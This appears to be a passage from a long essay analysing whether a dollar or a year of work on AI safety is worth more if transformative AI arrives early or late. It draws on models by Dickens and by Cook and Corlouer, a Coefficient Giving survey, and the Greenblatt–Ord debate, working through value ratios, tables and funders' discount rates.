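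The adjustment can also raise the ratio. Money for AI safety might grow faster than the supply of good researchers, especially if governments become involved. If the same work cost three times as much in the late world as in the early one, a ratio of 32 for work would become 96 for money.

A donor can also save money for later, unlike a year of working life. With 15 more years before AI arrives, a donor could invest a dollar at 5% and have about $2.10 to spend at the end. If the cost of research hadn't risen, this alone would lower an R of 32 to about 15.

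Returns to money may not be logarithmic either. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* uses a more general rule, in which the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ x^η, where x is total spending and an η of 1 gives logarithmic returns. According to the post, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work) assumes logarithmic returns to its grants by default, but in 2021 it used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly recommends health programmes in poor countries. At 0.375, twenty times the spending lowers the value of an extra dollar by a factor of about 3 instead of 20.

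Returns to AI safety probably don't follow the same pattern as those of a health charity, which can often expand a programme that already works. But Cotton-Barratt, replying to the post, wondered whether the returns to funding research might follow a different curve from the returns to doing it. Cotton-Barratt still favoured the logarithmic model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs, but thought a funder might find a great many chances to pay for mediocre research, especially after advertising a willingness to do so. The value of an extra dollar would then fall more slowly as spending grew, and the ratio for money would be lower than the ratio for work.

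## Models of research success, including those where money is worth less in a fast world

The crowding argument assumes that doubling the field's total effort does about as much good if AI comes soon as if it comes late. Models of research success instead calculate the value of a dollar from an account of how research makes AI safe. Under some accounts, a dollar is worth several times more in a fast world, where AI arrives early, while under others it is worth hundreds of times more in a slow one.

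### Dickens's three value functions

In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, Dickens mostly assumed that the value of an extra dollar rises in proportion to AI progress. He converted a forecast of AI's arrival into a rate of progress by dividing one by the number of years left. A dollar is then worth four times as much if AI is 5 years away as if it is 20 years away, which is equivalent to 2.5x for each decade sooner that AI arrives.

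Dickens defended the rule by comparing research to drawing ideas from an urn. Researchers draw the most promising ideas first, so each later draw is less likely to produce the one that matters. If AI is far off, there will be many draws, and someone else would probably find any given idea in time. The chance that one draw makes the difference therefore falls roughly in proportion to the years available. Dickens noted that this holds only for a very large urn, and that a more accurate version would make hedging look worse.

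The urn model gives a ratio of 4, the same as the crowding argument gives for a field that never grows. If annual effort stays constant, 20 years produce four times as much work as 5 years. If effort grows by 10% a year, they produce 9 times as much, and at 20% a year they produce 25 times as much. So a ratio of 4 is low if returns are logarithmic and the field keeps growing.

The rule gives strange results when AI is close. Counting from December 2026, the end of 2027 is about 1 year away and the end of 2035 about 9, so a dollar would be worth about 9 times as much if AI came at the earlier date. If AI were a month away, a dollar would be worth over 100 times as much as if it were 9 years away, although hardly anyone could turn a donation into safety research in a month. Dickens acknowledged that very fast progress might leave too little time to convert money into research.

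The forecasts Dickens used imply a much gentler decline. In April 2022, the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was 22 years until AGI, and one standard deviation multiplied or divided that by 2.7. A dollar would be worth about 7 times as much if AGI came one standard deviation early (around 2030) as if it came one standard deviation late (around 2081). Over those 51 years, each decade of delay in AGI would divide the dollar's value by only 1.5.

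Dickens also considered a threshold like that in his 2021 model of when to give, where everyone dies unless researchers do enough safety work before AGI arrives. He thought this was more realistic than a straight line, but the results depended too heavily on the choice of probability distributions. An extra dollar is worth a lot only if the total would otherwise end up very close to the amount needed. Faster AI progress could put that amount out of reach and make a dollar worth less. Donors would then want more money in slow worlds, the opposite of a hedge.

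His other objection to the threshold was that people tend to think extra research matters more when less of it gets done. That is a weak reason for preferring the straight line, because a value ratio is meant to measure whether extra research matters more in a fast world. The straight line's ratio of 4 can't count as independent evidence for a belief that was used to justify the straight line.

In the third function, wealth compounds until AGI arrives, and each dollar spent has a diminishing chance of solving the problem. A slow world gives today's dollar longer to grow, but it gives the rest of the donors' money longer to grow as well. Suppose that all the money grows at a rate r and that an extra dollar is worth 1 ÷ x^η when total spending is x. The value ratio between two arrival dates is then

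R = e^(r × (η − 1) × years between the dates)

With logarithmic returns, η and R are both 1, whatever the dates. Dickens assumed that returns diminish somewhat faster, using an η of 1.5 in one part of the essay and 2 in another. At 5% growth, with arrival in either 5 or 20 years, R is 1.5 when η is 1.5 and 2.1 when η is 2. If returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, R falls below 1. It would be 0.6 at an η of 0.375, the figure Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell. Forethought likewise lists the extra time for resources to grow as an advantage of late arrival.

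Dickens thought the compounding function might be more accurate than the straight line. Using it, he found no plausible inputs that would justify moving a donor's next dollar into a hedge. One of the exceptions he rejected as implausible required a hedge asset with a standard deviation of 300%. A ratio near 1 would lead to this finding against hedging, but so would the high returns he expected from borrowing to invest in a diversified portfolio.

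He wrote that he "basically made up these utility functions without any strong justification". He put a 75% chance on the straight-line function overstating the value of hedging, and thought someone who worked on AI safety would probably be better able to choose one.

### The threshold worked through

An invented example shows how much the ratio can change in a threshold model. Total effort is 1 unit in the fast world and 10 in the slow one. The unknown difficulty, D, follows a lognormal distribution (the bell curve on a logarithmic scale from the 2022 thread) with a median of 100 units. Its spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of D. One standard deviation is a factor of 2.7 when σ is 1 and a factor of 20 when σ is 3.

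For a world with total effort x, the distance from the median in standard deviations is

z = ln(x ÷ 100) ÷ σ

The chance of success is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. One more unit of effort raises this chance by the height of the bell curve at z, divided by σ × x. Since the height is proportional to e^(−z²/2), the value ratio is

R = 10 × e^(−(z fast² − z slow²) ÷ 2)

The factor of 10 comes from the crowding argument, and the exponential corrects it for how far each world is from the median. With a spread of 3, the fast world is 1.54 standard deviations below the median and the slow world is 0.77 below. The correction is 0.41, so R is about 4. With a spread of 1, the distances are 4.6 and 2.3 and the correction is 0.00035, so R is about 0.0035, which means an extra dollar is worth about 280 times as much in the slow world.

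| Spread σ | One standard deviation, as a factor | Chance of success in the fast world | Chance of success in the slow world | Value ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0002% | 1.1% | 0.0035 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.1% | 6% | 0.29 |
| 1.86 | 6.4 | 0.7% | 11% | 1 |
| 2.3 | 10 | 2.3% | 16% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 20 | 6% | 22% | 4.1 |

In this example, R falls below 1 only when the spread is under about 1.86, where the fast world has a 0.7% chance of success without the extra dollar. A donor would have to be very pessimistic about the fast world and fairly sure how hard the problem is, even though nobody has solved it. Cotton-Barratt's 30% test for ignorance corresponds to a spread of about 3. At a spread of 1.86, one tenfold range has a 46% chance of containing D, and at a spread of 1 it has a 75% chance.

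The lowest ratios also disappear if the donor has modest doubts about the spread. If a donor gives a 90% chance to a spread of 1 and a 10% chance to a spread of 3, averaging the value of an extra unit over both possibilities gives an R of 1.2 instead of 0.0035. Almost all the value of a dollar in the fast world comes from the 10% chance that the problem could be much easier than the narrow curve allows.

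The median matters too. If k is the slow world's effort divided by the fast world's, g is the geometric mean of the two efforts, and m is the median difficulty, all of these results follow from

R = k^(1 − ln(m ÷ g) ÷ σ²)

The ratio is above k whenever m is smaller than g. With a median of 1 unit instead of 100, the fast world has a 50% chance of success, and R is 13 at a spread of 3 and 142 at a spread of 1. At a spread of 1, the slow world already has a 99% chance of success, so an extra dollar there is nearly worthless. An optimist with a precise estimate of the difficulty could use the threshold model to justify a ratio higher than the 100 in the investment spreadsheet.

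Cotton-Barratt describes another model for people who know almost nothing, which also gives high ratios. It assumes that D has no natural scale and that the only evidence is that the work so far hasn't solved the problem. D then follows a Pareto distribution, and the chance that the next unit of work succeeds is α divided by the total work so far, where α is a constant that sets how quickly the chances tail off. From today's standpoint, the value of an extra unit at a later total x is proportional to 1 ÷ x^(1+α), because somebody may have solved the problem before then. If α is 0.5, a tenfold gap in effort gives an R of 32.

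The Pareto model implies a real chance of solving the problem at any moment, and Cotton-Barratt accepted that people might be confident they weren't that close. He also gave an example that favours the slow world. In it, a problem has a known solution that is slow and repetitive and takes 100,000 units of effort. There may be a quicker way, but the chance of success jumps once total effort reaches 100,000. If only the slow world will get near that figure, the most valuable dollar could well be the one that brings its total to 100,000.

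### Betting on the worlds where success is possible

The same arithmetic applies to a common argument for favouring long timelines, which Delaney lists in *What timelines to act on* as "playing to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that would rescue a losing hand. Someone who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone should expect that, if humanity does survive, AI came late. Success is more likely in futures where AI comes late, so money might do more good there.

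Delaney also lists an opposing argument, called "firefighting". If the danger is low overall, much of it probably comes from unusually early AI. The median catastrophe might fall at the 20th percentile of a person's timeline, so someone who mainly wants to prevent catastrophe should concentrate on fast worlds.

Each argument picks out the worlds where a particular outcome is most common, but the value of a dollar depends on how much it changes the odds. Suppose fast and slow arrival are equally likely, and the chance of success is 5% in the fast world and 50% in the slow one. Ten out of eleven surviving futures are then slow. But if the slow world has ten times as much effort, and the chance of success follows a lognormal curve as effort increases, a dollar is still 2.6 times as valuable in the fast world.

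| Chance of success, fast world | Chance of success, slow world | Share of surviving futures that are slow | R if effort is 10 times as large in the slow world | R if it is 3 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 99% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 20% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 50% | 91% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 50% | 71% | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 90% | 64% | 23 | 6.8 |

However good the odds are in the slow world, R can fall below 1 only if the fast world's chance of success is below 1.6% with a tenfold gap in effort, 7% with a threefold gap, or 12% with a twofold gap. Betting on winnable worlds therefore makes most sense when the field won't grow much between the two dates being compared. Even then, the odds have to improve sharply with a small increase in effort. For three times the effort to raise the chance of success from 5% to 50%, the spread would have to be about 0.67, narrower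 than any in the earlier table.

The odds could also be better in the slow world for reasons other than effort. Delaney suggests that advocates who expect the Trump administration to ignore them might do better to plan for longer timelines. If a later government were more willing to act, each unit of policy work might achieve more, which would make R for policy spending lower than in the table. For a pessimist defending a low ratio, changes of this kind are a better argument than the fact that most surviving futures are slow.

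The exact shape of the curve matters less. On a logistic curve, the odds of success rise by the same proportion with each doubling of effort. A tenfold gap then gives an R of 1.9 when the chances of success are 5% and 50%, and 0.6 when they are 1% and 20%.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* is a reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the logarithm of its odds of survival. By that measure, doubling effort on the logistic curve is worth the same from any starting point. R therefore equals the gap in effort, which is 10, even if the fast world is almost hopeless. But a donor who cares about survival itself should value doubling the odds far more from a 10% chance, where it adds 8 percentage points, than from one in a million, where it adds about one chance in a million.

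Dismissing worlds as hopeless can also become a habit. Someone who does it five times, discarding half of the remaining probability each time, ends up planning for a situation they originally gave a 3% chance. Delaney thought the reasons for acting on shorter timelines were slightly stronger overall, and tentatively suggested focusing on about the 30th percentile.

### Why a faster pace is not a ratio

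Dickens's 2021 model uses lognormal distributions for both the date of AGI and the cost of adequate research. Under its best plan, spending starts at 5% of capital a year if the median date for AGI is ten years away, but stays at or below about 1% if the median is a century away.

These rates don't mean that a dollar is worth five times as much in a fast world, because the best pace of spending can change even when R stays at 1. Suppose a donor's dollar does the same good in every world, so that R is 1, as long as it is spent before AGI arrives. The donor's investments return 5% a year. If there are even odds of AGI within ten years, the chance of it arriving in any one year is about 6.7%. A dollar kept for another year then has an expected value of 1.05 × 0.933, or 0.98, times that of a dollar spent now, so the donor should spend it. If there are even odds within a century, the yearly chance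 is 0.7% and the expected value of waiting rises to 1.04, so the donor should wait.

The best pace of spending also depends on what else the money could do. In an earlier draft of Dickens's model, money left over after safe AGI was worthless, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. The value ratio for safety spending excludes these other uses.

One could still calculate a ratio from the 2021 model, but as in the lognormal example, it would depend on how total spending by each date compared with the median cost of adequate research, and on the spread of that cost, so no single ratio corresponds to "5% a year". When a commenter asked about labour instead of money, Dickens tried a version in which the field had 1% of the workers it needed and recruitment returned 20% a year. With a median arrival date of 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit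 until then.

### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model in which one funder controls all the money meant for AI risk. Each year the funder divides it between research, influence over how companies develop AI, and savings. With the authors' central inputs, capital (M), research (K) and influence (I) change at these yearly rates:

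change in M = r × M − research spending − influence spending

change in K = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × K

change in I = c × (influence spending)^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

With an exponent of 0.3, doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. Existing research loses 3% of its value each year as AI methods change. Influence decays much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years. The factor c represents competition from others who want to influence AI developers. This competition cuts the influence a dollar buys by 40% between 2015 and 2022, and eventually by 98%. The return on capital, r, starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%.

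Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, P, in which each can partly replace the other. If AGI arrives when preparedness is P, then

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (P − P₀)))

where P₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds and s sets how steeply the odds improve around that point. The funder chooses the spending plan that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over all possible arrival dates and discounted by 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes that could make the work useless.

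Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases, when they were spending at most 3%. The best average rates for 2022–2030 were roughly these:

| Median date of AGI | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% a year | 30% a year | 35% a year |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

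A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median is 2030, and slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050. With more time, a funder facing a hard problem can let capital grow until it is enough to reach the steep part of the success curve. The best plan did 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year for a medium problem with a 2030 median, but only 1.6% better for a hard problem with a 2050 median. When Cook and Corlouer replaced the fixed inputs with ranges in a small set of simulations, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year.

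The model occasionally justifies a bet on winnable worlds. In one run with a median AGI date of 2030, the best plan was still to save for later arrival dates. This required a hard problem, a discount rate of only 0.5%, and research that could easily substitute for influence. Success was unlikely early on, but a few decades of growth could be enough to reach the steep part of the curve. In another run, with a median of 2050, the best plan was to spend quickly in case AGI came early, because research was a poor substitute for influence. So even within one model, the median date alone doesn't determine which worlds to bet on.

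Cook and Corlouer didn't calculate a value ratio, but their inputs imply one for a dollar already spent on research. On their curve, an extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of success in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance without it. Their central input for p is 10% if AGI comes immediately. If p is 50% when AGI comes 15 years later, and research and influence grow in step, an extra unit of preparedness is worth 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 0.36 times as much in the fast world. Over those 15 years, 36% of the research loses its value, which raises R to 0.36 ÷ 0.64 = 0.56.

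For influence, the same arithmetic gives an R of about 15, because only 2% of it would last 15 years. In this model, influence also helps the funder gain more influence, so the true figure would be lower. A donor using these inputs should expect lasting research to do more good per dollar if AI comes late, and short-lived influence to do more if it comes early.

The figure for research is probably too low, because the model mostly leaves out work by other people, which is the main reason to expect a dollar to be worth less in a slow world. Cook and Corlouer considered this poor treatment of outside research the model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines.

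### Trammell's criticism and the question of a deadline

Phil Trammell, an economist who has modelled how patient donors should time their giving, thought the approach was largely right for someone who controlled the whole AI safety budget and whose choices didn't affect anyone else's. A donor who controls only part of the budget has to allow for how other donors and AI developers will respond. That makes the problem a game, which soon becomes too hard to solve as details are added. Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the numerical conclusions unreliable.

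One of the mistakes concerned the "fire alarm", an optional feature that lets the funder learn that AGI is close and quickly spend some of the remaining money. Cook and Corlouer raised research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so the comparison between the two periods depends on the currency unit. If the funder spends $100 million a year, the spending term after the alarm is 32% as large as before when spending is measured in millions of dollars, but 1% as large when it is measured in dollars.

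Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after an alarm, and that measuring money in millions prevented the worst effects of the error. He proposed using the same exponent in both periods with a separate multiplier. He also thought a single funder was a reasonable simplification, because people working on AI risk shared a goal and probably had little effect on how much AI companies invested in safety or capabilities. In a later comment, Cook still described the fire alarm as "subtly problematic" and had not recalculated the results. He guessed that capital most likely wouldn't be useful late on and that more aggressive giving made sense.

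Another commenter doubted that funders could raise their spending that much without doing harm, such as by earning a reputation for waste. Donors might also already be funding every project that looked worthwhile, but the model assumes there is always another project to fund that is only slightly worse than the last. If good projects run out, and a fast world leaves no time to create more, the best pace of spending and the value of an extra dollar in that world would both be lower.

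More recently, in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about early-stage research, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson question whether donors need to spend before AGI at all. They make the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI. They think that a donor who takes advanced AI seriously could plausibly expect investment returns of 10x to 100x, and that markets don't seem to have priced this in. With a 10x return, saving is better if a dollar spent during the explosion does more than a tenth as much good as a dollar spent now, and with a 100x return the threshold falls to a hundredth.

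A dollar might fail even that test if people had already lost control of AI by then, or if so much money were available that more hardly mattered. The returns don't determine R either, because a donor could earn them whether the explosion came early or late. But if money can buy useful safety work during the explosion, a fast world leaves donors more time to spend than the date of AGI suggests. R would then depend on how much other people had spent before the explosion in each world and how much they planned to spend during it.

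## A funder's internal survey and forum analysts' judgements

Donors who don't trust any model of how research succeeds can ask people in the field for an overall judgement. Cotton-Barratt did this with a few researchers in 2015, and Coefficient Giving asked a related question in an internal survey in 2024. The survey's figures became public two years later, in an employee's essay whose main example is a career choice.

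### The Coefficient Giving survey

The multipliers of 3 for decisions made before 2029, 1 for 2029–2036 and one-third for later years come from *Timelines to what?*, an essay by Trevor Levin, who works on AI governance and policy grants at Coefficient Giving. The essay appeared in Multiplier, a newsletter by Coefficient Giving staff, and the Effective Altruism Forum reposted it on 11 June 2026 under his username, tlevin. Levin offers the multipliers as rough inputs for an exercise, not as the funder's policy.

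Levin took the figures from the median answers to a "slightly different question" in the 2024 survey, and he calls this reuse crude. He doesn't give the question's wording, the number of people who answered or the range of their answers, and Coefficient Giving hasn't published the survey.

The wording matters because people might give a different ratio for an hour of work than for a dollar. Someone who read "short timelines" in 2024 may also have had in mind a cutoff other than the start of 2029.

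The range matters because a median doesn't show how much the staff disagreed. Five people who answer 1, 1, 3, 10 and 30 have the same median as five people who all answer 3. Averaging the first group's answers gives 9 if the unit is a dollar in the later period, but about 2 if it is a dollar in the earlier period. The median is 3 either way, which is a good reason to use it.

The answers are also two years old. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. If the respondents didn't expect so much money so soon, they overestimated how neglected the years before 2029 would be, and the figure of 3 is too high. If they also underestimated spending in later years, the two mistakes could cancel out.

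### How much depends on the 3

Levin weighted Greenblatt's shares of decision importance by multipliers. The table repeats this calculation with different multipliers for the years before 2029 and the inverse of each for the years after 2036.

| When the decisions fall | No multiplier | Multiplier of 2 | Levin's multiplier of 3 | Multiplier of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 32% | 44% | 59% |
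| 2029–2032 | 25% | 26% | 24% | 20% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 21% | 19% | 16% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 21% | 13% | 6% |

The period before 2029 has the largest share at any multiplier above 1.7, and more than half of the total at any multiplier above 3.7.

Levin's numbers also imply that work is nine times as valuable if the decisions fall before 2029 as if they fall after 2036. He doesn't state this ratio, and the survey's respondents may not have agreed with it. If they compared short timelines with medium ones and medium with long, the product of the two medians may differ from the median they would have given for short against long.

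The decline is much steeper at first. The midpoints of the first period and of 2029–2036 are a little over five years apart, so a threefold drop between them equals a rate of about 8x per decade. If the midpoint for decisions after 2036 is 2045, the second threefold drop takes twelve years, a rate of 2.5x per decade.

Levin gives the example of a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective until 2036 and have no effect after that. If they plan as if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale) will arrive on a single date, the end of 2033, the two options have equal impact, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the impact.

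With Greenblatt's shares of importance instead, the student scores 63 points with the degree and 60 without it. The degree means missing decisions worth 15 points but having 1.4 times the impact on decisions worth 45. Levin's multiplier raises the value of the missed decisions from 15 points to 45, so the student scores 63 with the degree and 90 without it.

But the degree is the worse choice at any multiplier above 1.2, so Levin's conclusion would hold even if the survey's figure were twice as high as it should be. The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the comparison, because the degree makes no difference by then. Anyone who thinks R is modestly above 1 would therefore reach the same conclusion, so the example doesn't help show whether R is 2, 3 or 9.

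A grantmaker may need a more precise figure. As an invented example, suppose the same money could pay either for policy work in 2027 and 2028 or for training people who would work from 2029 to 2036. With no multiplier, the training grant is better if it adds more than a quarter as much impact in each of its eight years as the policy grant adds in each of its two. With a multiplier of 2 it has to add more than half as much, and with a multiplier of 3, more than three-quarters. Many training programmes could plausibly fall between a quarter and three-quarters, so the choice between 1, 2 and 3 would decide whether they get funded.

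Levin thought the arguments for higher ratios were about as good as those for lower ones. He wasn't sure that the field's current mix of work was far from what his weights imply. He was more sceptical of research aimed specifically at long timelines than of the master's degree, which would still be useful if AI didn't arrive before 2029. Researchers working on long timelines have to guess what AI development will look like in a very different world, and many other people will have time to do the same work.

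### Greenblatt's case for short timelines

Levin drew his arguments from Greenblatt, who had made them at greater length in reply to an essay by Toby Ord. Greenblatt thought that most people in the field, or at least most of its skilled labour, should focus on short timelines. He cited neglectedness and ease of targeting, and argued that people think more clearly about concrete, nearby situations. He also argued that short timelines are riskier, and that most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier worlds.

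The argument from risk depends on how high the risk is, and Greenblatt acknowledged that it was sensitive to his own views. On a success curve like Cook and Corlouer's, a little extra effort is worth most when the chance of success is 50%. If the risk is 10% when AI comes late and 40% when it comes early, the same effort is worth 2.7 times as much if AI comes early. If the risks are 60% and 95%, it is worth only a fifth as much. So a pessimist could accept that early AI is more dangerous and still conclude that R is below 1.

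Greenblatt also argued that work aimed at short timelines stays fairly useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. This lowers the R that someone needs before focusing on short timelines, but it isn't a reason for a higher estimate of R.

Greenblatt gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years. At that probability, if work aimed at short timelines and work aimed at long timelines were each useless in the other scenario, R would have to exceed 3 to justify the short-timelines work. If the short-timelines work instead keeps 70% of its value when AI comes late, and the long-timelines work keeps 30% of its value when AI comes early, R only has to exceed about 1.3. The 70% and 30% are invented, but they show that Greenblatt's advice could be right even if a dollar is worth only slightly more in the early world.

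One commenter challenged the assumption that focusing on short timelines does little harm if AI comes late. The commenter said that Anthropic and other companies had used the possibility of early AI to justify reaching the frontier of AI development, and had then pushed it forward. If work aimed at short timelines did half as much harm in the late world as work aimed at long timelines did good, the required R would rise from 1.3 to 6.4. The objection is much stronger against investing in an AI developer than against paying for, say, an independent test of its models.

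The counterargument Greenblatt took most seriously is that much of the field's work should go towards making a surviving civilisation as good as possible, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. Greenblatt disagreed with both claims but was very unsure. Delaney also counts the extra time to prepare for a good future as a reason to act on longer timelines, but notes that autocracies, notably China, may be more likely to lead AI development by then. A donor who wants to improve a surviving civilisation could have an R below 1 for that work and well above 1 for work on preventing a takeover.

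### Ord's case for a mixed portfolio

Ord's essay argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates because well-informed forecasters disagree so much. In July he told the podcast host Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. By this he meant AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubled the pace of scientific progress. His 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years.

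Ord agreed that work on short timelines has advantages, because it is more concrete and more neglected, and it prepares for the period when society is least ready. He wanted governments to give more weight to the possibility that advanced AI comes early. But he rejected general advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two, and preferred people to specialise in different time horizons so that the field covers the full range.

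In his essay, Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to any real influence. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. When Ord was deciding whether to write *The Precipice*, his earlier book on existential risk, he worried that AI might arrive first, but he now counts the book among the best things he has done.

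Ord acknowledged that direct work also gets a multiplier for being more neglected now, and that this can matter more than the risk of being late. He didn't put a number on it, but we can add one. Suppose a quick project does R units of good if AI comes early and 1 unit if it comes late, while a slow project does nothing if AI comes early. If p is the chance that AI comes before the slow project pays off, the slow project is better only if the good it does in the late world is more than

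1 + pR ÷ (1 − p)

| Chance that AI comes first | R = 1 | R = 3 | R = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 10 |

With Ord's 20% and an R of 3, the slow project has to be at least 1.75 times as good as the quick one in the late world. He thought people's best option was often several times better than their second best. Many slow projects would therefore pass this test, and some would pass even at an R of 9. He guessed that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should keep it about half the time.

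Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation of AI research within five years at about 50%. If a slow project became useless at that point, it would have to be 4 times as good as a fast one to be worth choosing when R is 3. Ord and Greenblatt could therefore agree that R is 3 and still recommend different projects, mostly because they disagree about when AI will arrive.

The type of project also matters. Ord pointed out that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AI were two years away but could be the most important project if it were ten years away, so R for that project is close to zero. He also expects the leading companies, the politicians in power and public opinion about AI to have changed by 2035. Work that depends on today's details should lose much of its value by then, while a research field or an organisation can keep growing. For example, Giving What We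 Can, the charitable giving organisation that Ord helped start in 2009, has attracted more than 10,000 people.

Ord suspected that the AI safety field might already be betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it, but he couldn't be sure because nobody knows the full mix of work. If half the field followed Greenblatt's advice next year, early arrival would be less neglected and R would fall. Levin wasn't sure of the mix either, and Delaney suggested measuring how much effort goes towards each set of timelines. Until someone does, it is hard to tell whether the next dollar should go to work that assumes short timelines, as the general argument recommends, or to work that assumes longer ones, to offset others having already followed that argument.

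### What the 30th percentile implies

Delaney's suggestion of acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's timelines is a verdict on the same arguments. It doesn't come with a value ratio, but we can work one out by treating it as a weighted median. Suppose a dollar has a leverage of R in every scenario in the earlier half of a donor's forecast, and 1 in every scenario in the later half. The total weight is then 0.5R + 0.5. For the 30th percentile to be the halfway point, 0.3R has to equal half of that total, so

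R = 0.25 ÷ (0.30 − 0.25) = 5

This is only an illustration, and small changes to the percentile change R a lot. The 35th percentile would give an R of 2.5, and the 27th would give 12.5. If leverage also falls by the same proportion with each percentile, instead of dropping suddenly at the median, acting on the 30th percentile implies that average leverage is only about 2.5 times as high in the earlier half as in the later half. A range of 2.5 to 5 is therefore a fairer reading than exactly 5.

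We can also convert Levin's multipliers into a percentile. If importance is spread evenly within each of his periods, the median important decision falls at the end of 2034 before he adjusts for leverage and in early 2030 afterwards. Early 2030 is the 22nd percentile of his original distribution, so he puts more weight on early dates than Delaney does. A multiplier of 2.2 instead of 3 would put Levin at the 30th percentile and reduce the ratio between his first and last periods from 9 to about 5. The comparison is rough because Delaney's percentiles refer to when AI arrives, while Levin's refer to when the important decisions fall.

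Some of Delaney's reasons for the 30th percentile have nothing to do with the value of a dollar in each scenario. One is that switching from short timelines to long ones is easier than the reverse, because there is time to make a new plan if AI doesn't arrive soon. On the other side, many people in the field are young and will have more influence later. Delaney thought that staff at leading AI companies should plan for earlier dates than high-school students should, even if they all had the same forecast. A funder has no career stage, so this suggestion may not apply to grants.

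### Other funders, and the value of money now

No other large AI safety funder appears to have published a value ratio, but one has said that R is above 1. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. One of his reasons was that his philanthropy is more needed in worlds where AI progresses faster.

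The fund already uses its evaluators' judgements to make curves that show how the value of an extra dollar changes as a project gets more money. If evaluators drew one set of curves for early AI and another for late AI, the fund could calculate R directly.

Funders more often compare money now with money later, which is a different ratio from R but related to it. In the simplest case, money that arrives in two years is useless if AI has already come and is otherwise worth as much as money today. The ratio of now to later is then 1 + pR ÷ (1 − p), the same formula as for Ord's book. With a 20% chance of AI arriving within the two years, a dollar now is worth 1.25 dollars later if R is 1, and 1.75 if R is 3. In principle, a donor could infer R from a preference for early money, but only if the risk of being too late is the whole reason for that preference, and most funders have other reasons.

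An early estimate comes from *Why Now Matters* (2015), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI would very likely have taken $10 million then over $20 million five years later, which implies a discount rate of at least 15% a year. The main reason was that very large funders might soon enter the field, which would make later money less valuable even if AI were still decades away.

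The discount rate was far higher at the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker for small and early projects, during a funding shortage after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. One of its managers guessed that $100 was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later, or about $350 six months later. The three-month figure compounds to 3.8x a year. But the manager expected large donations later that year, and a matching offer from Open Philanthropy would have run out within the six months. If the match added two dollars to every dollar given, it alone would have turned $100 into $300.

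A second manager doubted the numbers and said the practical comparison was between money in hand and money nobody had promised. The fund is now closing. *Closing the LTFF* notes that few others were making AI safety grants when the fund started in 2017, and that several funders now make many.

Coefficient Giving has also said that money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organisations need time to hire, expand and plan. It gave no ratio. Last year it set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, and in April 2026 it hired a programme officer for special projects on short timelines. Its other AI teams cover a range of arrival dates, so its overall approach is close to Ord's mixed portfolio. It thinks most of its work is worth doing even if AI comes late.

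The largest disagreement is over how much to spend before 2030. In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Carol N (2026) argued for 30–50% in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply on the blog of the grantmaking platform Manifund.

The reply's main argument is that other donors' money will grow as well. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until the money had grown tenfold, when others would be giving a trillion dollars a year. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of total funding, waiting reduces that share from 50% to 1%, so impact falls fiftyfold. This applies the crowding argument to when the donor gives instead of when advanced AI arrives. The example depends heavily on donors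 with AI wealth giving away that much and wanting to fund the same things.

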